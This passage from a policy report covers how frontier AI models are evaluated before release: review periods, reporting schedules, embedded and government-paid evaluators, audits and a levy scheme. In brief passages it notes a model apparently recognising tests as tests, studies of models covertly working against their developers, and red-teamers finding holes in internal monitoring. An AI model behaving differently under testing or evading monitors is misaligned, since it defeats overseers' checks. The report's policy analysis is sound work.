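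Gujarat also had dozens of roughly interchangeable audit firms, whereas very few organisations can test a frontier model for sabotage or for help with biological weapons. An evaluator may also need several rounds with a company's models to learn to test them well. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors need time to learn a client's business, and that advice seems to fit AI better than choosing an evaluator at random for each model.

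A second evaluator given the same AI checkpoint and tasks could make a cleaner comparison than the engineering colleges could, because a saved checkpoint stays the same while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But a surprise visit can catch a factory before its manager cleans up, whereas a model may recognise any test as a test, as GPT-6 Astra often seemed to. Even if two evaluators agreed, both could therefore be wrong about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

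Carpenter and colleagues studied FDA officials who felt pressure to approve drugs by a deadline. UK AISI and METR don't have to approve anything, so they don't face that pressure, and Apollo could decline to assess Claude Opus 4.6. But if time pressure can weaken reviews at an agency that has months to decide and can keep a product off the market, it would be surprising if a week with a new model were enough for a small outside team. This is an argument from analogy, though. The odds ratios come from reviews lasting months, so they can't be used to estimate how much evaluators would gain from a second week.

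Boeing's treatment of MCAS closely parallels the way AI developers write safety frameworks and apply them to their own models. A developer that underestimated a model in good faith could fail to apply its own strictest rules, much as MCAS did not receive close attention. The parallel is strongest for information that nobody has to report. An overseer might need to see discarded tests and staff objections as much as the results in a system card.

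A direct experiment on AI would be difficult because there are so few launches. If outside testers found a serious problem in 30% of models with a one-week window and 45% with two weeks, a trial would need about 160 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The public record since September 2024 contains 16 with a usable length. Researchers could get around this by giving many teams different amounts of time with models already on the market. That would measure what evaluators find with extra days, but not whether a developer would delay a launch because of those findings.

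## Proposals to change when a model is reviewed

Two main proposals would give overseers more time. The first still ties review to a model's release but protects a period for it beforehand, usually about 20 working days. The second reviews developers on a regular schedule, whether or not they are about to release anything. Protected time suits large jumps in capability, and it is the only one of the two that helps before a company publishes a model's weights. A regular schedule suits small updates and models that stay inside the company.

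### Twenty business days before release

The best-known benchmark is in Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code, where Samwald and colleagues write that evaluation teams need time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. They give "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent outside evaluators. miclchen quotes a passage from AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which also says that at least 20 business days are often needed. Outside evaluators helped write AEF-1, so the figure has support from people who do the testing.

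Charnock and colleagues at one point call the benchmark of 20 business days a requirement, but the Code introduces it with "for example", so a company could argue that a familiar test needs only five days. The Code also doesn't specify when the 20 days must fall. If they end on launch day, the evaluators get their full testing time, but the AI Office has no time to read the results before launch. Testing would have to start at least 25 business days before launch to give officials a week with the results.

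Evaluators can't enforce the benchmark. SecureBio helped develop AEF-1 and has adopted it, yet it had only eight days with GPT-5.5. Its policy is to disclose how much time it had and, if that wasn't enough, how this might have weakened its judgement of the risk. Readers then know how much weight to give the result, but the disclosure doesn't change the model's release date.

Longer access gives more assurance, but the developer has to assign staff to supervise it and may have to launch the model later. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with 20 business days or more can build tests for the particular model and repeat them often enough to get reliable statistics, instead of relying mostly on public benchmarks and other existing tools.

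Deeper access to a model can partly make up for a short evaluation period. An evaluator who can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word learns more from each answer, and so needs fewer of them. Extra documents help less, because evaluators with only a week may not have time to read them. A company that can't delay its launch could still improve the evaluation by giving evaluators more access to the model.

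### Letting a regulator authorise the release

Under release authorisation, a company needs a regulator's approval before releasing a model to the public, as drug companies do for new drugs in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a mild version for the federal scheme. The government's review would have a time limit, and the developer could release the model once it passed. To restrict the model for longer, officials would have to invoke a defined legal power and explain why.

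Reviewers would also have to choose one of five outcomes and give written reasons based on published standards:

- proceed;
- proceed with conditions;
- limited deployment;
- a bounded delay while the developer supplies more evidence;
- restriction under a named legal authority.

According to Tech Policy Press, the GPT-5.6 case showed that nobody had defined when the government's 30 days began, what would justify extending them or what would happen when they ran out. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, Carvao considers reviews risky without legal limits, appeal rights and protection from political interference.

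The main disagreement is over what should happen if the review isn't finished in time. Releasing the model by default prevents an understaffed or politically motivated agency from blocking a product by doing nothing. But it also means that the overseer can count only on the guaranteed period, as in the earlier bargaining example, where a guarantee of ten days led to an offer of exactly ten. A developer that answers questions slowly would use up part of that period without delaying its release.

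A hard deadline also carries a safety risk. Carpenter and colleagues found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines, although their data are disputed. The "bounded delay" on the list therefore matters because it lets reviewers ask for another ten days without claiming that the model is dangerous.

Release by default seems right for most models that a company runs on its own servers, since the company can still withdraw them. But making even this mild proposal mandatory for developers would probably require a new law, because the federal scheme is voluntary.

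### A clock that starts when the file is complete

A fixed review period provides very little protection if the developer can start it by submitting an incomplete file. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 4 February 2027 and submits its file on 7 January, 20 business days earlier. The file lacks the results from the version without safeguards, which arrive on 25 January. If the model is still unreleased on 8 February, the developer replaces it with a version it has trained further.

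| Rule for the 20 business days | Clock that decides the launch starts | Earliest launch |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the first delivery | 7 January | 4 February |
| Start when the file is complete | 25 January | 22 February |
| Start when complete, and restart after a material change | 8 February | 8 March |

Under the first rule, reviewers have the complete file for only eight business days. The second rule gives them all 20, but they spend the last ten reviewing a version the developer has already replaced. The third gives them 20 days with the version the public will get, and delays the launch by 32 calendar days compared with the original plan.

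The overseer could abuse the second rule by never accepting that a file is complete. It should therefore publish a checklist in advance and have perhaps five business days to name anything missing, after which the file would count as complete. A sensible checklist would include the checkpoint intended for release, access to the version with the fewest safeguards, the outside evaluators' reports and a numbered list of every test, including those the company dropped.

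The third rule depends on what counts as a material change. The EU Code offers a starting point, because it already requires a company to update its Model Report when a model's capabilities or behaviour change materially. Examples from Samwald and colleagues include further training, new tools and more computing power per answer. Correcting a spelling mistake in the model's standing instructions wouldn't count as a material change, but giving the model a web browser might.

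Restarting the clock can also discourage repairs. If reviewers found a flaw on day 18, retraining the model would fix it but add 20 business days. Many companies would instead choose a filter that hides most of the problem and adds no time.

A better rule would treat repairs differently from improvements. If the developer retrained the model to fix something the reviewers had found, the reviewers would repeat only the affected tests and a few general checks, perhaps in five business days. If the developer retrained the model to make it more capable, the full review period would start again. The Code already takes a similar approach to a company's own assessments, since the company needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

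A review clock that starts when the developer's file is complete is a compromise between two models in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a fixed period and a flexible one. A fixed period makes costs predictable, which may make companies and evaluators more willing to take part, but it is hard to choose the right length before evaluators understand the system. A flexible period lasts as long as the evaluators need, so developers can't plan a launch around it. With the compromise, the developer knows how long the review will last and can largely control when it starts by preparing its file properly.

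### Reviewing on a schedule instead

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, thinks that tying disclosure to releases is a mistake. He accepts that it is convenient, because companies already test models and publish system cards when they release them. But he argues that companies are often in a massive rush at that point, and people are pressed to finish anything that could block the release on time, even if its quality suffers. Safety researchers also use their time badly when they must write a document in a few days. The complaints about OpenAI's week of testing before GPT-4o fit this description.

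His second reason is that most of the risk probably comes from internal use. By the time a company releases a model, its staff have usually been working with it, and someone could already have stolen it. Making release the checkpoint may also teach staff to act as though the danger starts then. A rule based on releases is also awkward to apply to a model the company never releases, which matters most if that model is far more capable than anything the public can use.

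Greenblatt would prefer quarterly reports or, failing that, a report within, say, a month of each release. The quarterly reports would also cover some unreleased models. For example, a company might have to include a model that was clearly more capable than its public ones and that staff had used for longer than a set period. This rule could apply only above some absolute level of capability, and companies could delay disclosure to avoid revealing a coming product. He thinks a delay of a few months would probably be acceptable unless AI progress had sped up massively.

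He also says the main weakness of his proposal is that a quarterly report can arrive after a model has become dangerous, so overseers have to use results from an earlier model as evidence about a later one. He thinks this is fine if progress is slow and continuous, and if companies' safeguards are strong enough for the models they could plausibly train in the next several months, ideally six. If AI systems began to automate AI research and progress became much faster, companies could no longer maintain that safety margin, and reports would have to be more frequent.

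Greenblatt also doesn't want to move the deadline to the start of internal use, at least before any such acceleration. He expects this would make the rush even worse, and that companies would resist revealing unreleased models. He concedes that tying requirements to releases isn't obviously wrong, because alternatives may be too hard to establish.

Anthropic has already moved toward reviewing risks outside the release process. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, it decided whether a model needed stronger security as part of the release process, even though someone could have stolen the model as soon as training ended. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, introduced periodic Risk Reports, which give Anthropic a reason to examine its risks between launches. However, Anthropic wrote the policy and can change the schedule, which it could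 not do if the law required the reports.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed an even earlier review, with safety cases required before large training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough in a particular setting. The proposal would cover models that the company never planned to release, and could prevent harm that a report would only describe later.

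Nobody can fully test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a safety case made early in training would have to rely on forecasts, tests of smaller or older models, and the security around the training run. Later checkpoints would provide better evidence, so a series of short safety cases at planned points would probably be more useful than one long document at the start. OpenAI showed that a pause is possible by holding its large training run until 28 August, but it decided by itself when to resume.

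### How the proposals handle different models

Charnock and colleagues would reduce the depth of access for minor updates, but even their lowest access level includes at least 20 business days, which seems excessive for small, frequent updates. If a developer slightly improved a hosted model every month, each review would take 28 calendar days and end just as the next version arrived. The 12 reviews a year for that one model would take about 240 working days, enough to occupy a team of evaluators full-time.

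The EU Code doesn't require outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already assessed. The company makes this comparison itself. To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different risk scenario, must score at most negligibly higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks, and must have no known difference likely to increase the risk materially.

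Many small changes could also add up to a large one. The Code lets companies disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. If a company made ten updates that each raised a score by 2%, and compared each version only with the one before it, the score would rise by 22% without any single update looking important. Comparing each version with the last one that outsiders had tested would solve most of this problem. A quarterly report could then cover three monthly updates together, with a short section for each.

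The schedule is much weaker when there is a large jump in capability, because evidence from the old model is then least useful for predicting what the new one can do. UK AISI's forecast for its simulated company network failed in this way with GPT-6.2 Astra, and a company that had planned its safeguards around a similar forecast would have had no safety margin left.

Periodic reports can also arrive too late to affect a launch. If OpenAI had owed reports on 1 September and 1 December 2026, and the September report had covered only released models, overseers would have received the report on GPT-6 Astra 89 days after its launch on 3 September. Protected time before release would have given them the results while they could still affect the launch. Twenty business days may be too short for a model that needs new kinds of tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest a possible arrangement of more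 than 20 business days, with full access to the model's internals, for large jumps in capability when the decision to deploy depends on the results.

A review tied to release never begins for a model used only inside the company. Under a quarterly schedule that covered internal models, an overseer would wait at most about three months to hear of a new one, or about six weeks on average if starting dates were unrelated to reporting dates. That wait is a serious weakness if the company is using the model to help build its successor. A company could also maximize the wait by introducing each model just after a report.

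The schedule could still cover many models before their release. If staff used each model for 60 days before launch and reports came out every 91 days, about two-thirds of models would appear in a report before launch, provided that launch dates were unrelated to reporting dates and companies didn't delay disclosure. A short notice at the start of internal use would help with the rest. Greenblatt reasonably objects to a full report at that point, but a notice with the model's name, its first-use date and a rough estimate of its capabilities would take an hour to write.

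A company that intends to publish a model's weights should have to wait until the review ends, even if reviewers need longer than planned, because it can't recall the copies afterward. Reviewers also need to fine-tune the model themselves, since anyone who downloads it can train away its safeguards, and fine-tuning takes longer than asking the model questions.

Delaying the publication of a model's weights may be less disruptive than it seems, because a company could let people use the model on its own servers during a longer review. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model by about three weeks in 2025, which suggests that such a wait is commercially bearable. Publishing weights helps oversight because METR and others can then test the model without the company's permission. Their tests help people understand the model but are no substitute for checking it before publication.

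Such a rule would be hard to apply worldwide, because a developer in a country without the rule could publish a model's weights and people everywhere else could download them. A single government could still make companies within its jurisdiction wait.

### Industry's objections

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned two-page submission, is one of the clearest statements of the industry's case. Germany's public lobbying register lists it among the documents that Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, Microsoft's German subsidiary, sent to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025 (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

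In its response to the second draft of the EU Code, Microsoft objected to giving outside evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. It said this went far beyond existing practice, in which companies gave selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It wanted the Code to recognise outside work after deployment, such as independent research and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws).

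Existing practice is a poor guide here because it produces the short windows that the proposal is meant to fix. Evaluation after deployment helps if a company can still repair or withdraw the model, but it can't prevent the first harm. Microsoft's objection to "non-restrictive" access was stronger, because such access could have exposed sensitive systems. Under the final Code, evaluators should get "adequate" access instead, and companies can require them to protect confidential information.

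Microsoft also opposed six-monthly reports on whether companies were following their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks were adequate. It argued that the reports would divert safety engineers and researchers into redundant paperwork, and that companies should instead report when a model's risk profile had shifted substantially. Twelve European digital associations later complained that the third draft's reporting obligations were still too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

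Greenblatt worries about wasting safety researchers' time too, but he sees regular reports as a way to avoid it. A quarterly report would save time if it replaced most of the paperwork at launch, but would add to the burden if companies had to do both. Suppose a report takes ten people two weeks. Four a year would take 400 working days, less than two full-time employees work in a year. A large developer can spare that time, but it could be a real burden for a small one, and the Code allows simpler rules for small companies.

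Reporting only when the risk has changed would take less work, but it would let the company decide whether anything had changed. The final Code calls for an assessment of the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework. It also keeps the six-monthly Model Report updates, with their exceptions. This seems a fair answer to the complaint about redundant reports, although Greenblatt would consider six months too long.

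Confidentiality is a separate concern. Microsoft warned that detailed documentation could expose trade secrets, such as how a model's architecture differs from standard practice. Charnock and colleagues add that someone who evaluates several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They suggest confidentiality agreements, expiring accounts, on-site rooms for reading documents, and interfaces that let evaluators study a model without copying it.

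These precautions take staff time, but the risk depends mostly on what evaluators can see rather than how many days they have. An evaluator who can only send questions to a model learns few additional secrets in the fourth week. The secrecy objection is therefore stronger against deep access than against a longer review period.

A company can also lose customers because of a longer review. If the rule covers every developer in a market, rivals have to wait too, so the order of launches should stay roughly the same. The company loses more customers if some competitors are exempt. Carvao reports that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants government reviews to finish within "a few days or a few weeks". A review of twenty business days could just about meet that standard, but not if the review period restarted several times.

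Many companies would prefer to decide for themselves whether and when to use outside assessments. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that member firms use them "where appropriate". This position has some merit, because a developer may know which test would be most informative. But an assessment that the developer can schedule or skip gives little assurance to an overseer who is unsure whether to trust that developer.

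A reader of Greenblatt's proposal raised a more troubling objection, that requiring checks before release could encourage companies to keep their best models private. A delay of twenty business days probably wouldn't make a company give up the income from a flagship model, but a six-month review might, especially if the company could use the model to speed up its own research in the meantime. Long reviews before release are therefore safer if the overseer can also see which models the company is using internally.

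### Combining the two

The two approaches work well together if they cover different material. A regular report could address what changes slowly or matters before release, including the company's security, its use of internal models, its testing methods and the tests it dropped. A pre-release review could then focus on how the new model differs from the last one that outsiders examined. Evaluators who already knew the company's systems would need less time to set up. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also attributes this advantage to continuous assessment.

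| Type of model | Before release | On a schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Small update | Automated checks against the last version that outsiders tested | Cover in the next quarterly report |
| Large jump in capability | At least 20 business days with the complete file, then release unless the overseer gives reasons for delay | Report on internal use and on the safety margin |
| Internal use only | No release to review | Notice at first use, then quarterly reports; safety cases during large training runs |
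| Published weights | No release until the review ends | Report on the plans to publish and on fine-tuning tests |

The EU Code already has a launch report and regular updates, and lacks only the protected time before release. Europe could therefore adopt much of this combination by changing the delivery date and extending the regular reports to important internal models. The United States would need more new legislation, since neither its federal scheme nor its state laws guarantee a review.

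Reviews before release need an overseer with enough staff for busy periods. Suppose ten developers each submit three major models a year, and each review takes eight people 20 business days. With about 240 working days in a year, an average of 2.5 reviews would be under way at any time, needing 20 people. But companies often launch in response to one another. If five models arrived in the same fortnight, the overseer would need 40 people, roughly the whole safety unit of the EU AI Office. The overseer would also need the power to hold a release, or at least to extend the review, because a developer could otherwise refuse a request for more time.

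Regular reports are easier to staff because the overseer can spread them out. If ten developers filed quarterly reports on staggered dates, one would arrive about every nine days. The overseer would still need a legal right to information about unreleased models and enough continuing access to them to check the reports. It would also need a way to act between reports, since a company that discovers a serious problem shouldn't be able to wait until its next report to disclose it. Requiring a safety case before training continues would take the most expertise, because officials would have to judge a forecast about an unfinished model. They would also have to be willing to stop an expensive training run if they weren't convinced.

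## Proposals to change who does the evaluating

A longer review does less good if the developer picks the reviewer and can edit the report. Under the private arrangements companies had set up by early December 2026, the developer still chose its evaluators, and the published terms gave those evaluators no power to delay a release. Publication terms have improved more, because Anthropic has given up its veto over what METR writes about the company. Developers could instead pay a levy to a public body that assigns evaluators to them. On the assumptions below, this would cost about $38 million a year and require about 60 qualified evaluators, who are probably harder to find than the money.

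### Evaluators the developer invites

Under Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code, companies commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and good information security. Companies must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the independent tests without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train the next model on the test questions.

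Besides the exemption for similarly safe models, the Code lets a company skip outside evaluation if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

A call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks. To launch on 4 February 2027, the company would have to publish its call by 10 December 2026, or earlier if people took time off for Christmas.

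The exemption for failed searches gets easier to use as evaluators get scarcer, and the company decides for itself who is qualified. Measure 7.4 lets the AI Office check this by requiring the Model Report to justify any exemption or explain the company's choice of evaluator. But the company can submit that report on launch day.

Measure 7.4 also lets evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements. In practice, an agreement can give the developer that control. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's experiments in fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, to see whether a malicious user could make it dangerous. OpenAI set guidelines on which recommendations were in scope. METR made 17, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group, who could act on them. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the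 review, which came out about 11 weeks after the model's release.

Evaluators could bargain better if they all asked for the same terms. AEF-1, the standard that outside evaluators helped write, sets "minimum operating conditions" for their work, including enough technical access to answer the question they are studying. Charnock and colleagues think such standards would also save evaluators and developers time in negotiations. But SecureBio, which has adopted AEF-1, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish its latest review for the company.

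### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with standing access inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso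 de empleado* (2026).

The architecture exception could matter if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic worries about leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

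METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. METR could therefore probably warn the public before a launch, which OpenAI's older contracts prevented, unless the warning fell into a redaction category.

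Anthropic doesn't seem to have offered all of this at first. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published its own list of terms, including private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. A well-known evaluator seems to have some bargaining power when a company has publicly promised to let one in.

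Less prominent evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and METR is alone in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without permission, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law stops it from ending the arrangement.

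OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, each on different terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as a pilot. The details below come mainly from the agreements as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | What it examines | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with six people | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
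| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Not stated | Not stated |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Four months is a large improvement on the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra. The evaluators can also see training data, monitoring records and unreleased models, which few outsiders had seen before. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential.

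But the evaluators have less access than employees do. OpenAI approves the members of the research teams in many cases and can choose which of its staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages.

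OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. That is better than banning such conversations outright, but an employee with a complaint about management may not want management to arrange the meeting.

Under these terms, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the claim or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might say that colleagues ignored a warning from a monitoring system. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

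OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, since an engineer can be wrong and a published rumour is hard to take back. But the company has the least reason to confirm whatever embarrasses it most, and evaluators without access to its Slack will find it harder to prove such things themselves. The right to report refusals partly makes up for this, because readers will wonder about a statement OpenAI declines to confirm if it has confirmed most of the others.

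As thezvi notes, none of the four organisations in the pilot will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI concedes that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which may come closer to such a check because it would cover how test results inform release decisions.

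Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the programme a retreat from Altman's promise, according to thezvi. They may have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their claim.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, lists this among the seven principles the company set out in September. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because early publication would help attackers, but it can also delay publication of a finding until after the model's release. If an evaluator reported a problem ten days before release and the company had 30 days to fix it, the public would hear about it 20 days after release.

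### Auditors and what they check

An audit checks whether a company does what it says it does, while a model evaluation examines the model's behavior. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction between confirming that a developer tested its model properly and testing the model with independent methods.

Suppose a company requires staff to investigate every serious alert from its monitoring system within an hour. An auditor could pick 100 alerts at random and check the records. A tester would try to get a model to misbehave without setting off an alert. The company could investigate all 100 alerts on time and still have a monitor that misses most sabotage.

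In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. An auditor who only read alert records would probably have missed them. But an auditor could check whether OpenAI fixed them by the date it had promised, or whether staff had dropped an unfavourable test from a report. Some of this checking needs less specialised knowledge of AI, so ordinary auditing firms could do it.

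*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence to place in an audit. The levels range from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Such labels would help because "independently audited" could otherwise describe either a two-week document review or a year of work inside the company.

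OpenAI's pilots seem closer to the bottom of that scale, because their scope is limited and most are short or have no stated length. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is closer to continuous assurance. Neither looks able to withstand determined deception, because each company still runs the systems that hold the evidence.

The White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed on 29 September, relies on auditing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers:

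- internal controls that monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees both and receives their reports.

CNA (2026) reported that the signatories agreed on deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. They are to hire the auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditor may spend its first month without agreed standards to audit against. The board committees are also supposed to review compliance by 31 January, which means a committee could review compliance with standards its company adopted the same day.

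A second review in the summer would easily fix this. The larger weakness is that each company hires its own auditor, and the companies write the standards together. The Accord is also voluntary, and its four layers don't include a public report. An auditor who found a serious problem would tell the board committee, which could presumably ask management to delay a launch, but customers and regulators might never hear about it. Crowell & Moring adds that companies meeting to set joint standards could raise antitrust concerns.

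OpenAI has said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These assessments can supply useful evidence, but a study of one training run can't replace an audit of the company's controls.

State law is moving towards compulsory audits. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. California lawmakers have worked on who may do the auditing, through SB 813 and AB 1405, and Crowell & Moring describes the state's new laws as creating a process for validating AI auditors. The two approaches complement each other, because requiring an audit achieves little when any consultant can claim to be an auditor. Even with validation, a developer could still choose the most lenient firm that qualifies.

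An annual audit is also a poor check on individual releases. A company that launches a model every two months would release about six between audits. The auditor could examine how the company decided to release each one, which might improve future decisions but would come too late to affect those already made.

### Assessors paid by the government

The United States has non-profit research centres that work almost entirely for the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department use some of them, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors under Executive Order 14409. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

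Under the order, the NSA's director both helps set the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The proposal addresses this weakness because a research centre could catch mistakes in the process, while cleared officials would still make the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that another step would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts.

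A research centre would be more independent of OpenAI than a contractor OpenAI pays, but less independent of the administration, which could tell it not to publish, as officials reportedly told CAISI. The proposal wouldn't create a power to delay a release, because the order doesn't contain one. Its best use may be to add people with security clearances to a field that has very few evaluators.

### Private regulators that compete for clients

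*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system. Governments would decide what results they want, such as a low rate of accidents, and license private regulators that could show they achieved those results. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete, which should encourage them to invent better and cheaper ways of checking AI systems.

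The idea responds to two problems. Governments struggle to write technical rules as fast as the technology changes, and leaving the rules to industry lets companies make choices that belong to voters. A private regulator could also work in many countries and pay higher salaries than a government agency. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a client of these regulators, but the proposal dates from 2019, before the company existed.

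The obvious risk is that companies will shop for leniency. Suppose a private regulator could earn an extra $5 million a year by going easy on its clients, and losing its licence would cost it $40 million. If the government has a 10% chance of catching it each year, the expected loss is $4 million, and leniency pays. At 15%, the expected loss is $6 million, and it doesn't. In general, leniency pays if

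*g* > *qL*,

where *g* is the extra profit, *q* the chance of losing the licence and *L* its value.

Governments can keep *q* high when bad results are common. Hadfield and Clark give the example of fraudulent transactions. A bank regulator that missed many of them would soon have a visibly worse record than its rivals. Disasters from frontier AI are rarer. If a lenient regulator let the yearly chance of a disaster rise from one in 1,000 to one in 200, the government would still have a 95% chance of seeing none in ten years, compared with 99% under a strict regulator. A clean record would therefore barely help the government tell the two regulators apart.

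The government could test the private regulators by giving each one a model with, say, 20 deliberately planted flaws and publishing how many it found. A regulator that found 10 when its competitors found 16 would be under pressure to explain why. But someone in government would need the skill to plant realistic flaws, which brings back part of the shortage of expertise that private regulators are meant to solve.

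Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulatory markets won't suit every situation. Such markets seem to be a better fit for frequent, measurable harms than for decisions about whether to release the most capable models.

### A levy with assigned evaluators

A simpler way to stop developers from shopping around for evaluators is to take away their choice of evaluator. The design below, an illustration made for this report, borrows random assignment and central payment from the Gujarat trial of pollution auditors.

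Developers above a revenue threshold would pay a yearly levy into a fund run by a public body. The body would keep a list of qualified evaluators and randomly assign one to each developer for two or three years, long enough to learn the developer's systems. The fund would pay the evaluator a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper work, whatever the result. A developer could object to an evaluator with a specific conflict of interest, but couldn't nominate a replacement.

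The evaluator would send its report to the developer and the overseer on the same day. If they disagreed about redactions, the public body would decide within ten days. The body could also extend a review once if it gave written reasons. A second team would repeat part of some evaluations to check the first team's work.

Like the earlier estimate for reviews before release, the staffing estimate is based on ten developers and 30 major models a year. It also includes the work evaluators do between launches.

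| Task | Assumption | Working days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews before release | 30 models, with eight people for 20 days each | 4,800 |
| Repeat checks | Six models, with eight people for ten days each | 480 |
| Building new tests | Half the time that the reviews take | 2,400 |
| Models in internal use | Four visits a year to each developer, with four people for ten days each | 1,600 |
| Total | | 9,280 |

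If each evaluator has 200 days a year for this work after holidays and training, the scheme needs 46 people. That is too few for busy periods, because five simultaneous reviews would occupy 40 of them. A staff of 60 would leave some slack. The basic requirement falls to 27 if there are half as many major models, and rises to 85 if each review takes twice as long.

At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, 60 evaluators would cost $21 million a year. Another 15 people to run the scheme would cost about $5 million at the same rate. Allowing $400,000 of computing for each of the 30 models adds $12 million, for a total of about $38 million.

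If ten developers each paid $3.8 million, the split would be unfair to one with revenue of $500 million, which would pay almost 0.8% of its revenue. If the ten had combined revenue of $100 billion and paid in proportion, each would pay 0.038% of its revenue, and that developer would pay about $190,000.

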